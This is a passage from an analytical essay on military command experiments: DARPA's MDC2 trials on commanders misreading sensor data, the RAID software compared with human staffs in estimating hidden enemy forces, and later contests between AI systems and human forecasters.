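Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge addressed that weakness in 2019. They gave one of the games to 290 graduate students, some before and some after the students worked on a business case in an ordinary class. Nobody told the students that the case was related to the training. The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which the data that seemed to support launching left out the most important evidence. Students who had already played the game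 were less likely to choose the solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. The timing depended on the course schedule rather than random assignment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the case is much closer to a real decision than a questionnaire is.

A 2021 review by the Dutch researchers Hans Korteling, Jasmin Gerritsma and Alexander Toet found only a dozen studies that had tested whether the effects of debiasing training lasted at least two weeks or carried over to a different task. Only one of them tested carry-over. The reviewers concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

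## The MDC2 experiments: commanders with abundant sensor data

DARPA's Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control programme, or MDC2, came closer to showing how often analysts are wrong about an enemy, which Tolcott's experiment could not do. From 2004 to 2007, American soldiers fought simulated battles while a computer recorded where the enemy really was. Researchers could compare a commander's view of the enemy with both the truth and what his own sensors had shown him.

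### A force that depended on information

The U.S. Army was then considering a future force of fast, lightly armoured vehicles, which would be easier to send abroad than heavy tanks. To make up for the thinner armour, the force would find the enemy from far away with drones and ground sensors and destroy him with precise long-range weapons. In its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2006), the Pentagon promised that the networked force would have "high survivability". In *Battle Command Teams' Workload, Situational Understanding, and Shared Mental Models*, Sterling and Burns (2005) quote the Army's formula, which was to "see first, understand first, and act first".

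DARPA had been working on a command system for this force since October 2000. DARPA's *Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control* (2003), the call for bids that led to MDC2, says that the prototype already showed that a much smaller staff might be able to run a unit. DARPA wanted to extend the system to several units, their higher headquarters and soldiers on foot, while keeping each user "informed but not overburdened".

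Nobody knew whether people could absorb so much information. Lickteig, Sanders and colleagues, who studied the human side of the earlier experiments, saw the challenge as building machines that would improve command rather than impede it. In *Battle of Cognition*, the book that came out of MDC2, Kott (2007) asked whether the commander's mind might be the weakest part of such a force.

### Three records of each battle

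The Blue soldiers sat in mock-up vehicles with elaborate information systems. Software combined the sensor reports into one shared picture, and other tools helped the soldiers direct their sensors, move their units and check what their long-range fire had hit. Well-trained military professionals played Red. A simulation calculated how vehicles moved, what each sensor could detect and what each shot did.

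Kott and colleagues report that instruments and human observers recorded the true state of the battle, the information available to Blue, and what Blue's soldiers understood. The researchers' measures combined the location, condition, importance and number of Red's forces.

The separate records let researchers tell the sensors' failures from the commander's. If four Red vehicles are hiding in a wood, and Blue's drones find three but the commander talks and acts as if there were one, the drones have missed one vehicle and the commander has overlooked two that were on his screen. A better drone might have found the fourth vehicle, but it would not have corrected the commander's error.

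### Correct about 60% of the time

Commanders assessed the available information correctly only about 60% of the time. They and their staffs surprisingly often dismissed or misinterpreted correct information that was in front of them. They also thought their picture of the battle was more complete and accurate than it was. Kott and colleagues suspect that the advanced sensors and displays gave them a false sense of security.

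Kott and colleagues say that "a kind of 'belief persistence'" appeared to be a common cause. That is plausible, because a commander who has built a plan around one picture of Red has to rethink a great deal if he accepts a report that contradicts it. But a commander with too much to read may also just miss the report. Overload alone should make him miss supporting and contradicting reports about equally often, while belief persistence should skew his mistakes towards what he already thought. Kott and colleagues do not report this comparison, so belief persistence is their interpretation of the gap, not something they measured separately.

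The researchers also give little detail about how they scored comprehension. They inferred it partly from what the soldiers said and did, which could make a commander look unaware of tanks he knew about but had no reason to mention. If the scorers knew where Red was, hindsight may also have made the correct reading seem more obvious to them than it was to the commander.

It is hard to say how bad 60% is without knowing how many options the commanders had. Guessing between two roads would be right about 50% of the time, but 60% would be impressive if there were ten possible positions.

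The published accounts also come from the programme's own staff. Kott was a DARPA programme manager, and the publisher describes his book as the culmination of research by DARPA and the US military. *The Battle of Cognition against the Tyranny of Information Overload* (Bates, 2010) discusses the results from outside the programme, but Bates, a student at the Naval War College, drew on Kott's book, so his paper does not independently confirm them.

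The findings reflected badly on a command system DARPA had paid for, which makes them easier to believe. But DARPA was also developing software to estimate the enemy's situation, and evidence that human staffs misread their data strengthened the case for that software.

### Too much caution and too little

Commanders frequently overestimated the threat and slowed their advance unnecessarily to collect more information. They also significantly underestimated it and came into close contact with Red before they knew enough, which made their force more vulnerable.

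Underestimating the threat was probably the more dangerous error for such a lightly armoured force. Red's sensors were weaker than Blue's and effective only at short range, so a Blue commander who got too close by mistake let Red see him and lost the information advantage that was supposed to make up for his force's thin armour.

A general warning to be more careful might have stopped some commanders from blundering into Red, but it would have slowed others who were already too cautious.

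### More than half of all decisions

Over half of the decisions in the experiments were about acquiring information. The sensors differed in what they could detect, how much ground they covered and how quickly their reports arrived. They belonged to different organisations, with different rules about who could move them and when. The commander often made managing the sensors his main job and delegated other tasks. Participants considered "seeing" the hardest task and "shooting" the easiest. They also struggled to tell whether a target they had hit could still fight.

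A force that depends on finding the enemy first should put a lot of effort into looking for him, so this does not by itself show bad judgement. Douglas Peters and colleagues make a stronger criticism in "Addiction to Information", a section of their chapter in *Battle of Cognition*. Bates recounts that they saw some commanders delay important decisions because they might learn more, sometimes putting their force in greater danger.

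Whether another look is worth the delay depends partly on how well the commander will interpret the result. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance of an ambush in a wood beside his road. He would lose ten vehicles in an ambush, and a detour would take time worth three vehicles to him. His expected loss from driving on is two vehicles, so he should not take the detour. If a drone could settle the question, he would take the detour only when the ambush was real, and his expected loss would fall to 0.6 vehicles. The drone is therefore worth waiting for if the delay is worth less than 1.4 vehicles to him.

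Now imagine that he reads the drone's film correctly only 60% of the time, whether or not Red is there, and acts on what he thinks he saw. His expected loss is

0.2 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10) + 0.8 × 0.4 × 3 = 2.12

This is slightly worse than if he had never sent the drone, even before counting the delay. The detour is worth taking only if the chance of an ambush is above 30%, and even when he thinks he sees one on film, the chance is only 27%. If he knew how often he misread films, he would therefore ignore this one. But a commander who overestimates his own understanding, as those in MDC2 did, will trust what he thinks he saw. The numbers in this example are invented, and the programme's 60% does not measure how often commanders misread a single film.

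Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data* that with AI, commanders and staffs spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it. That would relieve them of much of the work that occupied the MDC2 commanders, but it would reduce misreadings like theirs only if the extra time, or the AI, improved interpretation.

### Places nobody had looked

Commanders had trouble keeping track of which parts of the battlefield their sensors had covered and when. Poorly arranged sensors left critical gaps in coverage, which commanders commonly failed to notice. Kott and colleagues link these gaps directly to mistakes about where Red was and how close it was, which made an ambush more likely.

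An empty area on a map can mean that a drone searched it and found nothing, or that no drone has been there. In the example of the wood, the chance of an ambush is 20% before any search. If a drone that would spot an ambush nine times out of ten flies over and sees nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If no drone has flown over, it is still 20%. A commander who assumes that an unsearched wood has been searched will think it is far safer than it is.

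Dayan and Meir made a similar mistake about the switched-off listening devices in 1973. A map showing when a sensor last covered each area would help a commander avoid this mistake, while training him to question his view of the enemy might not. The map would also counter the attitude that Kott and colleagues sum up as "I can see it all".

### When talking to others made things worse

A second opinion might help prevent a decision maker from misreading a screen. In one MDC2 experiment, the researchers examined seven episodes in which decision makers collaborated with others.

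| Effect of the collaboration | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Improved awareness of the situation | 3 |
| Distracted the decision maker from something more critical | 2 |
| Reinforced a wrong interpretation | 2 |

Seven episodes are too few to show how often collaboration helps. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of helpful episodes could plausibly be from about 10% to 82%. The episodes do show that collaboration can do harm, provided the researchers judged each one correctly.

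Kott and colleagues think collaboration can strengthen a mistaken view when other people appear to go along with it. A subordinate may say nothing because he agrees, is busy or does not want to contradict his commander. Even sincere agreement may add little evidence if everyone is looking at the same display. If three officers are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right 65% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes because they misread the same symbols, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, but the commander may feel much more certain. Halevi faced a similar problem hours before the Hamas attack, when his aide reported that the intelligence officials all agreed.

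A commander could learn more from his subordinates by asking what each of them sees before giving his own view. This would not reveal a gap in sensor coverage that none of them had noticed, and Kott and colleagues found that collaboration did not help with such gaps.

A conversation can also do harm by distracting a commander, even if everything in it is true. Peters and colleagues concluded that the more a decision maker shifted his attention, the more shallowly he thought about the overall picture. They also saw commanders fixate on individual pieces of information on their screens and lose sight of the battle as a whole.

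### The same screen, different understandings

Commanders also often assumed, mistakenly, that their subordinates knew their intent because everyone could see the same display. But a captain who sees his company beside a bridge on a map cannot tell from the map whether he is there to cross the bridge, guard it or draw Red's attention away from somewhere else. Kott and colleagues warn that staff who do not understand the commander's intent may be less likely to act on their own initiative.

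Sterling and Burns found a similar gap between confidence and agreement in a separate Army experiment at Fort Knox in June 2004. Commanders of the simulated division and brigades rated their understanding of the situation at around 70% of the maximum. But when participants chose the two most serious threats to the operation from a list of 22, agreement was low and did not improve as the experiment went on.

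Some disagreement was reasonable, since an aviation commander and an infantry commander may face different dangers. The teams had also never worked together and had received little training. Sterling and Burns could not check who was right because both sides were free to depart from any script, so there were no predetermined correct answers to score against. MDC2 avoided that problem by continuously recording the simulated battle.

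### Why better information still won battles

Despite these failures, the difference between the information available to Blue and to Red was a key predictor of the outcome in MDC2. Blue's prospects improved as it detected more of Red's high-priority targets, and Blue's soldiers learned that preventing Red from seeing them was critical to winning.

This is compatible with poor comprehension, because a gunner who knows where a tank is can destroy it even if his commander has misunderstood what Red is trying to do. Winning may also explain some of the relationship, since a side that is winning can destroy the enemy's sensors and so widen its information advantage. Part of Blue's advantage came from good judgement, because Blue had to keep Red at a distance.

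More sensors can therefore help a commander win without correcting his misjudgements. As a rough illustration, if Blue's sensors detect 70% of Red's force and the commander correctly understands 60% of what they detect, he correctly understands 42% of the force. Raising detection to 90% would increase that to 54%, while raising his comprehension to 80% instead would increase it to 56%.

The first calculation assumes that the commander understands the same share of the information when there is more of it. If the extra reports overwhelmed him and his comprehension fell below 47%, he would know less about Red with the better sensors than with the old ones.

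## The RAID experiments: human staffs compared with software

Commanders in the MDC2 battles read the available information correctly only about 60% of the time, but nobody knew how well anyone could have done with the same reports. A second DARPA programme, Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), provided a comparison. From 2004 to 2008, it developed software that estimated where hidden enemy forces were and what they would do next. Blue commanders fought simulated battles using estimates from either a human staff or the RAID software.

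The Army had reason to want help predicting an enemy's actions. *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy's) Mind* (Kott, 2007) quotes Colonel Joe Moore, who commanded the resident enemy force at the Army's National Training Center from 2001 to 2005. Moore said visiting units could rarely predict where his troops were or what they intended.

An estimate can be wrong because the staff reasoned badly, its scouts saw little, or the enemy hid well. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, therefore compared human and software estimates made from the same reports. If a staff places a Red team 200 metres from its true position, the error alone does not show why, but if software using the same reports comes within 80 metres, the staff probably missed something it could have used.

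### How the software made an estimate

CADET, a planning tool that preceded RAID, turned an officer's sketch of an attack into a detailed timetable. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes a test in which nine officers graded CADET's plans and those of human staffs without knowing which were which. The average marks were almost the same, at 4.2 for CADET and 4.4 for the humans. CADET applied rules, such as expecting shellfire when one Blue unit passed through another's lines within range of enemy guns, and it ignored deception. Its plans seemed to anticipate the enemy several moves ahead, although the program did not look ahead at all. Experienced officers can evidently mistake the use of rules for foresight, which is a good reason to test prediction software against a live opponent, as DARPA did with RAID.

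RAID started with a three-dimensional map of the city, down to the doors and windows, and with figures for each side's speed and weapons. During the battle it received the positions of Blue's units and their reports of the enemy, such as machine-gun fire from a window.

*Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations* (Kott and Ownby, 2005) describes a part of the software that looked for hidden teams and deceptions. When more than one hypothesis about Red's hidden forces was likely, it kept several, each with a probability, its assumptions and links to the evidence behind it. The software took into account what Red would have to give up to carry out a deception and what Red would gain if it worked. It gave special attention to hypotheses that would help Red if Blue accepted them, since Red has most reason to plant those.

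McEneaney and Singh, in *Robustness Against Deception in Unmanned Vehicle Decision Making*, set out the mathematics of one such method in research that DARPA helped to fund. Each possible state of the battle receives a score:

log(probability) + κ × cost

The probability comes from the observations. The cost is what Blue can expect to lose if the battle continues from that state. The parameter κ (kappa) represents how cautious Blue wants to be. Blue then acts as if the state with the highest score were the true one.

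Suppose a Red rocket team has disappeared. Based on the reports, there is an 80% chance that the team is in an empty warehouse and a 20% chance that it is in a school overlooking Blue's route. Blue can expect to lose one soldier if the team is in the warehouse and five if it is in the school.

| Possible hiding place | Probability | Expected loss | Score when κ = 0 | Score when κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
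| Warehouse | 80% | 1 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| School | 20% | 5 | −1.61 | 0.89 |

When κ is zero, Blue goes by probability alone and plans for the warehouse. When κ is 0.5, Blue plans for the school, although the warehouse is four times as likely. This deliberate bias towards dangerous possibilities can improve Blue's decisions while making its estimate of Red's position less accurate, so the decisions and the estimate need separate tests.

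Another part of RAID searched for moves and countermoves using Linguistic Geometry, a technique developed by Boris Stilman of the University of Colorado Denver. The program took a Blue goal, such as reaching a building, and worked out several ways to get there, how Red could block each one, and how Blue could respond. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) puts the complexity of the early battles at a number with more than 10,000 digits. The program could not examine every possibility, so it grouped related sequences of moves and searched among the groups. The search produced predicted moves for Red and recommended moves for Blue.

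Real fighters sometimes lose their nerve or charge when they should wait. *Real-Time Agent Characterization and Prediction* (Parunak, Brueckner and colleagues) describes the part of RAID that inferred each team's goals and emotions from its movements. For each team, the program created simulated copies, called ghosts, and started them 30 minutes in the past. Each ghost had its own mix of desires, such as surviving or avoiding combat, and its own tendency to fear and anger. The ghosts moved through a record of that period, reacting to gunfire, casualties and cover.

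The program then compared each ghost's final position with the real team's position. It bred new ghosts from the closest matches and ran the best ones into the future to predict where the team would go. If a team had repeatedly retreated from gunfire, timid ghosts would match it best, and the program would predict another retreat.

The software continuously matched its ghosts to each team's behavior, so a team that began to behave differently would eventually get different ghosts. A staff officer who has decided that a team is timid has to notice the change and revise his own judgment.

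### The wargames

DARPA and the Army tested RAID in six experiments, according to UCD Engineering News' *linguistic geometry*. An experiment usually consisted of 20 to 30 battles of around two hours each, spread over about two weeks. Blue typically had five armoured vehicles and 18 teams of four soldiers. Red had 20 teams of three insurgents with assault rifles and rocket launchers, who moved slightly faster because they knew the city.

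The organisers based the missions on real fighting in places such as Mogadishu and Fallujah. In one mission, Blue had to protect four buildings, and some Red teams started closer to them than Blue did. Red sometimes attacked all four and sometimes only one or two. Blue's commander usually tried to defend them all but occasionally gave one up to protect the others better.

Five or six people, typically retired officers with special training in playing an enemy, commanded Red. They had free play, so they could choose their own actions instead of following a script. They sat apart from Blue, and nobody told them whether Blue's commander had a human staff or RAID. In interviews afterwards, they could not tell which they had faced.

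The Blue commander was a serving or retired officer. In half of the games he had a staff of four, who estimated Red's situation and advised him. In the other half he had no staff and brought up RAID's latest estimate with a click, usually every 5 to 15 minutes. RAID received the same reports as the staff would have. A commander at this level would not normally have a staff of four during a street battle, so the games compared RAID with more human help than he would have in the field. On the other hand, everyone sat in a comfortable conference room, and nobody was in danger.

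DARPA's call for bids, *Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID)* (2004), required the organisation running the experiments to be independent of the companies building the software. This was a useful safeguard, but participants in the programme wrote the main accounts of the results. Kott managed RAID, Ownby worked for a DARPA contractor and Milks worked for the defence company Lockheed Martin.

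### Phase I: battles with nothing hidden

In 2005 DARPA held two experiments in which both sides could see every unit, as in chess. The organisers stopped the clock every 15 minutes to give the commander new predictions and advice. The same commander fought each battle twice, several days apart, once with the staff and once with RAID, in varying order.

Ownby and Kott scored Blue on its progress, how many Red fighters it killed, and how well it avoided losing soldiers and harming civilians. Blue scored higher with RAID in 11 of the 18 pairs. If RAID and the staff were equally good, RAID would win at least 11 pairs by chance about 24% of the time.

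The average scores are somewhat better evidence because they take account of how much Blue won or lost by.

| Experiment | Pairs | Average score with RAID | Average score with a staff | Chance of so large a lead by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, April 2005 | 9 | 82.0 | 79.2 | 7% |
| Second, 2005 | 9 | 75.5 | 72.3 | 19% |

When the two experiments are combined, the probability of so large a lead arising by luck falls to about 5%. But most of the lead in the first experiment came from two of its nine battles, which RAID won by 9.7 and 11.9 points. Its average lead in the other seven was half a point.

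The scores are also a poor measure of who estimated Red better, because RAID gave advice as well as estimates. Blue commanders had to follow its general recommendations and could depart from them only as needed to carry them out. A commander might have scored higher because RAID's plan was good, even if its picture of Red was no better than the staff's. The commanders credited both the predictions and the plans, which had helped them understand the importance of timing.

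The forecasts of Red's movements, which looked up to 30 minutes ahead, are a more direct test. On average, the staffs' errors were twice as large as RAID's. In some games RAID correctly predicted the movement of 19 of the 20 Red teams to within one building. At worst, it predicted, for example, that a team would go round one side of a building when the team went round the other.

Everyone could already see where Red was, so the staffs failed at projection, not perception.

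RAID did little better than the staffs at spotting deception. Red attempted nine feints; RAID detected four and the staffs detected three. Ownby and Kott acknowledge that this difference is not statistically significant. The counts are also hard to interpret without the number of false alarms, because software that called every movement a feint would detect all nine.

RAID had a clearer advantage in recognising demoralised Red teams. Red's players acted out fear or aggression in some of their teams and logged what they did, so the researchers knew which teams were affected. In the second experiment, RAID and the staffs generally identified the same demoralised teams, but RAID identified them 10 to 15 minutes sooner. Parunak and colleagues report a similar result from 11 games with two cowardly teams in each. Human observers found 13 of the 22 cowardly teams, and the software found 12 of those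 13 much earlier.

In another 16 games, the software correctly labelled 68% of the cowardly teams but only 5% of the aggressive ones, which tended to die before the ghosts could match their behaviour.

### Measuring errors when Red could hide

In later games, the organisers told each side about only 20 to 25% of the opposing force at the start. Blue had to find the rest using its soldiers' reports and sensor data, while Red hid, set ambushes and used civilian spies.

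Kott and Milks measured the error of each estimate as a single distance. They adapted circular error probable, a measure of weapon accuracy equal to the radius of a circle around the aim point that contains half the shots. They imagined a circle around every position where RAID or the staff had placed a Red team, then enlarged all the circles equally until together they contained half of Red's real positions. Their radius was then the error of the estimate.

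Suppose four Red teams are 20, 40, 300 and 900 metres from the nearest estimated position. The error is 40 metres, because circles of that radius around the estimated positions contain two of the four teams. A second estimate, with distances of 50, 60, 70 and 80 metres, has an error of 60 metres. The first estimate therefore counts as more accurate, even though it misses two teams by at least 300 metres and the second is within 80 metres of all four. Kott and Milks acknowledge this drawback and say that using a circle containing 60% of the real positions could lead to significantly different conclusions.

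On this measure, RAID did clearly better than the staffs.

| Result | RAID | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Error that 60% of estimates did not exceed | 76 metres | 115 metres |
| Share of estimates with an error of 50 metres or less | 33.9% | 9.6% |

Twenty positions chosen at random in the battle area, which was two kilometres square, would typically have an error of about 210 metres. If the fighting stayed within one square kilometre, as it did in Phase I, the error would be just over 100 metres. Many of the staffs' estimates would then have been little better than random, which seems unlikely for experienced officers who knew at the start where a fifth of Red was.

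The measure may also depend on very few of the hidden teams. In the games that Parunak and colleagues analysed, Blue could see on average fewer than half of the surviving Red teams at any time. If Blue could see eight of twenty teams and marked them correctly, the error would depend on the two hidden teams closest to an estimated position and not on the other ten.

Parunak and colleagues found that RAID's median error in predicting where Red would be in 15 minutes was smaller than the staffs' median error in estimating where Red was at that moment. They calculated that RAID's advantage was very unlikely to be due to chance, but they compared 1,405 RAID predictions with 102 from the staffs, and each set came from only 18 games. Predictions from the same game tend to be right or wrong together. If Red hides well at the start, for example, a whole series of them may be wrong. The evidence is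 therefore weaker than if each one had come from a separate game.

In 2007, Kott wrote in *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy's) Mind* that RAID's predictions were "comparable" to a staff's and only occasionally significantly more accurate. But Kott and colleagues later reported that RAID's average error was significantly lower. The two reports may cover different experiments or versions of the software, which changed about every six months. RAID would be useful even if it was only as accurate as a staff, because it was faster and needed fewer people.

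### Did the staffs hold on to a pattern?

Kott and colleagues mainly blame cognitive biases for the staffs' larger errors. Military specialists and psychologists found many similarities between how the staffs and the software reasoned. But the staffs often fixated on a pattern and discounted the evidence against it. This often led to gross errors because Red was clever and quick to invent new methods.

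This explanation is plausible because a team might play two or three battles in a day, and an officer who had seen Red attack all four buildings in the morning could easily expect the same that afternoon.

The researchers observed this behaviour but did not test what caused it. To do that, they could have had Red repeat its methods in some battles and change them in others. If pattern fixation was the cause, the staffs should have lost much more accuracy than RAID when Red changed its methods. Kott and colleagues do not report such a comparison, or how often the staffs discounted contrary evidence.

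The accuracy figures cannot make up for this. A staff could be badly wrong about nearly half of Red's teams without changing its measured error, so the measure can miss the gross errors that pattern fixation is supposed to produce. The 39-metre difference between RAID and the staffs is also fairly small in a city battle.

Phase I participants gave a simpler explanation in interviews. They said RAID was better at considering the whole battlefield and did not get distracted by single events. In Ownby and Kott's words, it "did not forget, did not overlook, and kept track of all fireteams". Four people watching 20 enemy teams can lose track of some of them even if they aren't attached to any theory about Red. But the interviews do not rule out pattern fixation, because an officer who has it may not notice.

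Some of the results suggest that the staffs were slow to update their estimates. They generally reached the same conclusions as RAID about which Red teams were demoralised, but 10 to 15 minutes later. If pattern fixation had led them to misjudge those teams, they should have disagreed with RAID. Their estimates of Red's positions also improved during the battle, as RAID's did.

However, slowness and bias can be hard to tell apart. The analyst at the river who gave every contrary report a ratio of 0.9 would also have reached the right answer eventually. To distinguish them, researchers would need to know whether the staffs were slow to accept all new reports or only reports that contradicted what they already believed.

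Delays in recording estimates may have added to the staffs' errors. The software automatically logged its estimate of each Red team's position for every minute of the battle. Staff members had to work out each estimate and enter it on a form, which they did about every 15 minutes. If a staff's estimate was as accurate as RAID's, with an error of 76 metres, and the Red team then walked for about a minute at right angles to that error, covering 86 metres, the error would grow to 115 metres. Even short delays could therefore have mattered, although many Red teams stayed still and the researchers gave the staffs software to speed up the recording.

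Time pressure does not fully explain the staffs' larger errors. In Phase I, the clock stopped every 15 minutes and nobody had to search for Red, yet the staffs' forecast error was still twice RAID's. The staffs may have struggled to work out how 20 teams would move and react to one another over the next half-hour, which software can do better than even completely open-minded people.

RAID may also have benefited from learned patterns. Its developers used the same battle simulator to study both sides' tactics. Red's officers chose where to send their teams, but the simulator turned many of their orders into a series of automatic actions. Because the developers had seen many such actions, RAID might have predicted them better than it would predict real insurgents. If so, some of its advantage came from knowledge the staffs lacked rather than from better use of the reports.

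Ownby and Kott wrote in 2006 that they were adding measurements to later experiments to find out why RAID did better. Forgetting, slow updating and the difficulty of the calculations are still serious alternatives to pattern fixation as explanations for the published results. The results are stronger evidence that the staffs could have made better estimates than they are for any one explanation of why the staffs did not.

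### Staffs that collaborated more were less accurate

Kott and colleagues also found that staff members' picture of Red tended to be less accurate when they collaborated more often. They suggest that discussion took attention the staff needed to follow the battle. If so, the finding is evidence of overload as well as bias, although discussion can also reinforce a shared mistake, as it sometimes did in MDC2.

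Poor accuracy could also lead to more discussion, because a staff that has lost track of Red has more to talk about. Suppose staffs hold ten discussions in an easy battle, with an average error of 80 metres, and twenty in a hard one, with an average error of 120 metres, and that discussion has no effect on the error. More discussion will still be correlated with less accuracy. Comparing several staffs in the same battle would remove the difference in difficulty, but some staffs might still talk more because they were confused.

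Kott and colleagues report that more accurate estimates went with higher battle scores, as one would expect if knowing where Red is helps Blue to win. But if the comparison includes games with RAID, the commanders in those games were also following its advice, and good advice could have raised their scores.

### Could Red learn to deceive the software?

Red did not know when it was fighting RAID, so it could not adapt its deceptions to the software. This made the comparison with human staffs fairer, but the experiments did not show how RAID would perform against an adaptive opponent who knew how the software worked.

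McEneaney and Singh studied the problem in a small simulated game. Red has four ground vehicles and tries to get at least one of them to a valuable Blue target. Blue has two armed drones, which need at least two turns to move from one route to the other. Red can conceal vehicles on one route and use decoys on the other. Blue loses one point for each Red vehicle that survives and 20 if Red captures the target.

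If Blue believed the most probable picture, Red could exploit this with decoys. Blue lost fewer points when it also gave some weight, κ, to danger, and it did best with κ between 0.5 and 0.6. But with a large κ it did worse than if it had ignored danger. At the extreme, Blue ignores its sensors and always assumes the worst.

A Red commander who knew the software was cautious could exploit that too. He might keep a few men near a valuable building so that Blue held back troops to guard it, while the main attack went elsewhere. The right amount of caution depends on the battle, so DARPA could not rely on one value of κ against every enemy.

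McEneaney and Singh also tested a method that works out what false beliefs Red could create in Blue and what Red would have to give up to create them. This method did best, but the number of possibilities it has to consider can multiply with every turn. If Red has ten options per turn, five turns could give 100,000 combinations. McEneaney and Singh therefore expected Blue might have to use the simpler method in larger battles.

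Red could also have exploited the ghosts. In one Phase I battle, RAID identified a team near Blue's flank as cowardly, so Blue's commander did not reinforce the flank, and the team never attacked. Red's players were acting out their teams' emotions in these games, not trying to fool the software. A Red commander who knew how the ghosts worked could have a reliable team hang back until RAID called it cowardly, then send it against the exposed flank. The software averaged its measure of a team's character over 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, so the team might not need to hang back for long.

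Parunak and colleagues recognise that different states of mind can produce the same behaviour, so the software can predict a team well until circumstances change, then suddenly get it wrong. They suggest provoking the team to see how it reacts. Blue could send a patrol towards a supposedly cowardly team and see whether it runs. A clever enemy might order the team to run, but would then have to give up ground to maintain the deception.

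In their research agenda, Kott and Ownby also warned that Red might use the software's pattern recognition to deceive Blue. People have the same weakness, but an enemy who captured a copy of the software could test deceptions on it until one worked, which he could not do with a particular human staff. That deception might then work against every unit using the same version.

### What happened to RAID

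In August 2007 the Army tried RAID with soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey. A company commander and his subordinates used it in a command vehicle, and staff at battalion headquarters also had it. The software took enemy sightings and friendly positions from the Army's battlefield computer network and estimated where ambushes, hidden troops and roadside bombs might be. Soldiers in the vehicle made dozens of requests to it during a typical several-hour mission. According to Kott's 2007 article, they gave the researchers encouraging feedback and asked for more features.

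Retired officers who advised DARPA saw RAID as an aid to thinking. Major General Waldo Freeman was sceptical at first but came to believe it could help commanders think about a problem under pressure. Brigadier General Wayne Hall suggested treating RAID's prediction as a hypothesis and using surveillance to check it. This would give the commander a chance to discover an error before acting on the software's advice.

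*Stilman to apply DARPA RAID technology to Army FBCB2 battle-management program* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, November 2007) reported that Stilman's company had won a two-year contract to integrate RAID with the same battlefield network. DARPA and the Army were also working to add RAID to the Army's main intelligence system. Its developers planned to break RAID into separate services so that an analyst could, for example, request an estimate of roadside bomb threats without running the whole program.

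Another Army project combined RAID with a tool for planning reconnaissance. It was meant to show how uncertainty and danger changed across the battlefield and to recommend searches where both were high.

Stilman's search for moves and countermoves lasted longer than any other part of RAID, under the name LG-RAID. In a comparison by Parunak and colleagues, the ghosts predicted more accurately than Stilman's program in all but two missions. However, the researchers had built the ghosts themselves, and Stilman's program could also recommend what Blue should do.

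Stevens, Eifert and colleagues later studied LG-RAID as a training tool. A government-funded project, *LG-RAID technology for Interactive 4D Overlay Tool for Joint Mission Planning System*, aimed to show mission planners animations of their routes and the risks along them. According to Wikipedia's draft article *Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID)*, the Army, Navy, Air Force, DARPA and Missile Defense Agency had funded 18 follow-on projects by 2021.

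## Later studies of people working with machine estimates

Software such as RAID might free a staff from a fixed idea of the enemy, or it might only replace that idea with another fixed one. An officer who accepts the software's estimate without checking it no longer relies on his own learned patterns, but he will be just as surprised if the enemy does something the software did not predict.

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters. There is much less evidence on what soldiers and analysts do with machine estimates.

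### Forecasting contests between people and AI

The best comparisons come from contests in which people and AI systems give probabilities for future events. In spring 2026 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, put the same 99 questions to ten professional forecasters and ten leading AI systems, or bots. The topics included geopolitics, elections and nuclear risks, but also business and sport. Sixty-three questions were yes-or-no, nine were multiple choice and 21 asked for a number on a continuous scale.

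Metaculus combined each team's forecasts and scored the teams against each other. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores for every season.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
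| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Individual professionals kept a small edge. Four of the ten finished above every bot, down from nine in the spring. In the spring, the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on the other two kinds, though the samples were small.

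A second contest, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, including ACLED, which records political violence. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

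The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, however, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human record. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' company and has an interest in the result, but the institute concedes that its estimate grows less reliable with time. The Metaculus contest avoids the problem because both teams answered the same questions in the same season. Its results point the same way. So does the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, the first won by an AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

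### A good average can hide a missed war

Many forecasting studies use the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) defines as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) may have compared a median with a mean when it reported that experts were far ahead of OpenAI's o3 model. It gives Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.0225 for the experts and 0.1352 for o3. The experts' score is a median, and their mean was 0.1573. If o3's score is a mean, as Brier scores usually are, the experts did slightly worse on average.

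An average score is also a poor measure of how well a forecaster warns of rare events. Suppose war breaks out in one week out of 100. One forecaster puts the chance of war at 1% every week and scores 0.0099. Another puts it at 60% in the week of the war, 40% in ten calm weeks that look threatening, and 1% in the rest. She gets a worse score, 0.0177, although only she gave a useful warning.

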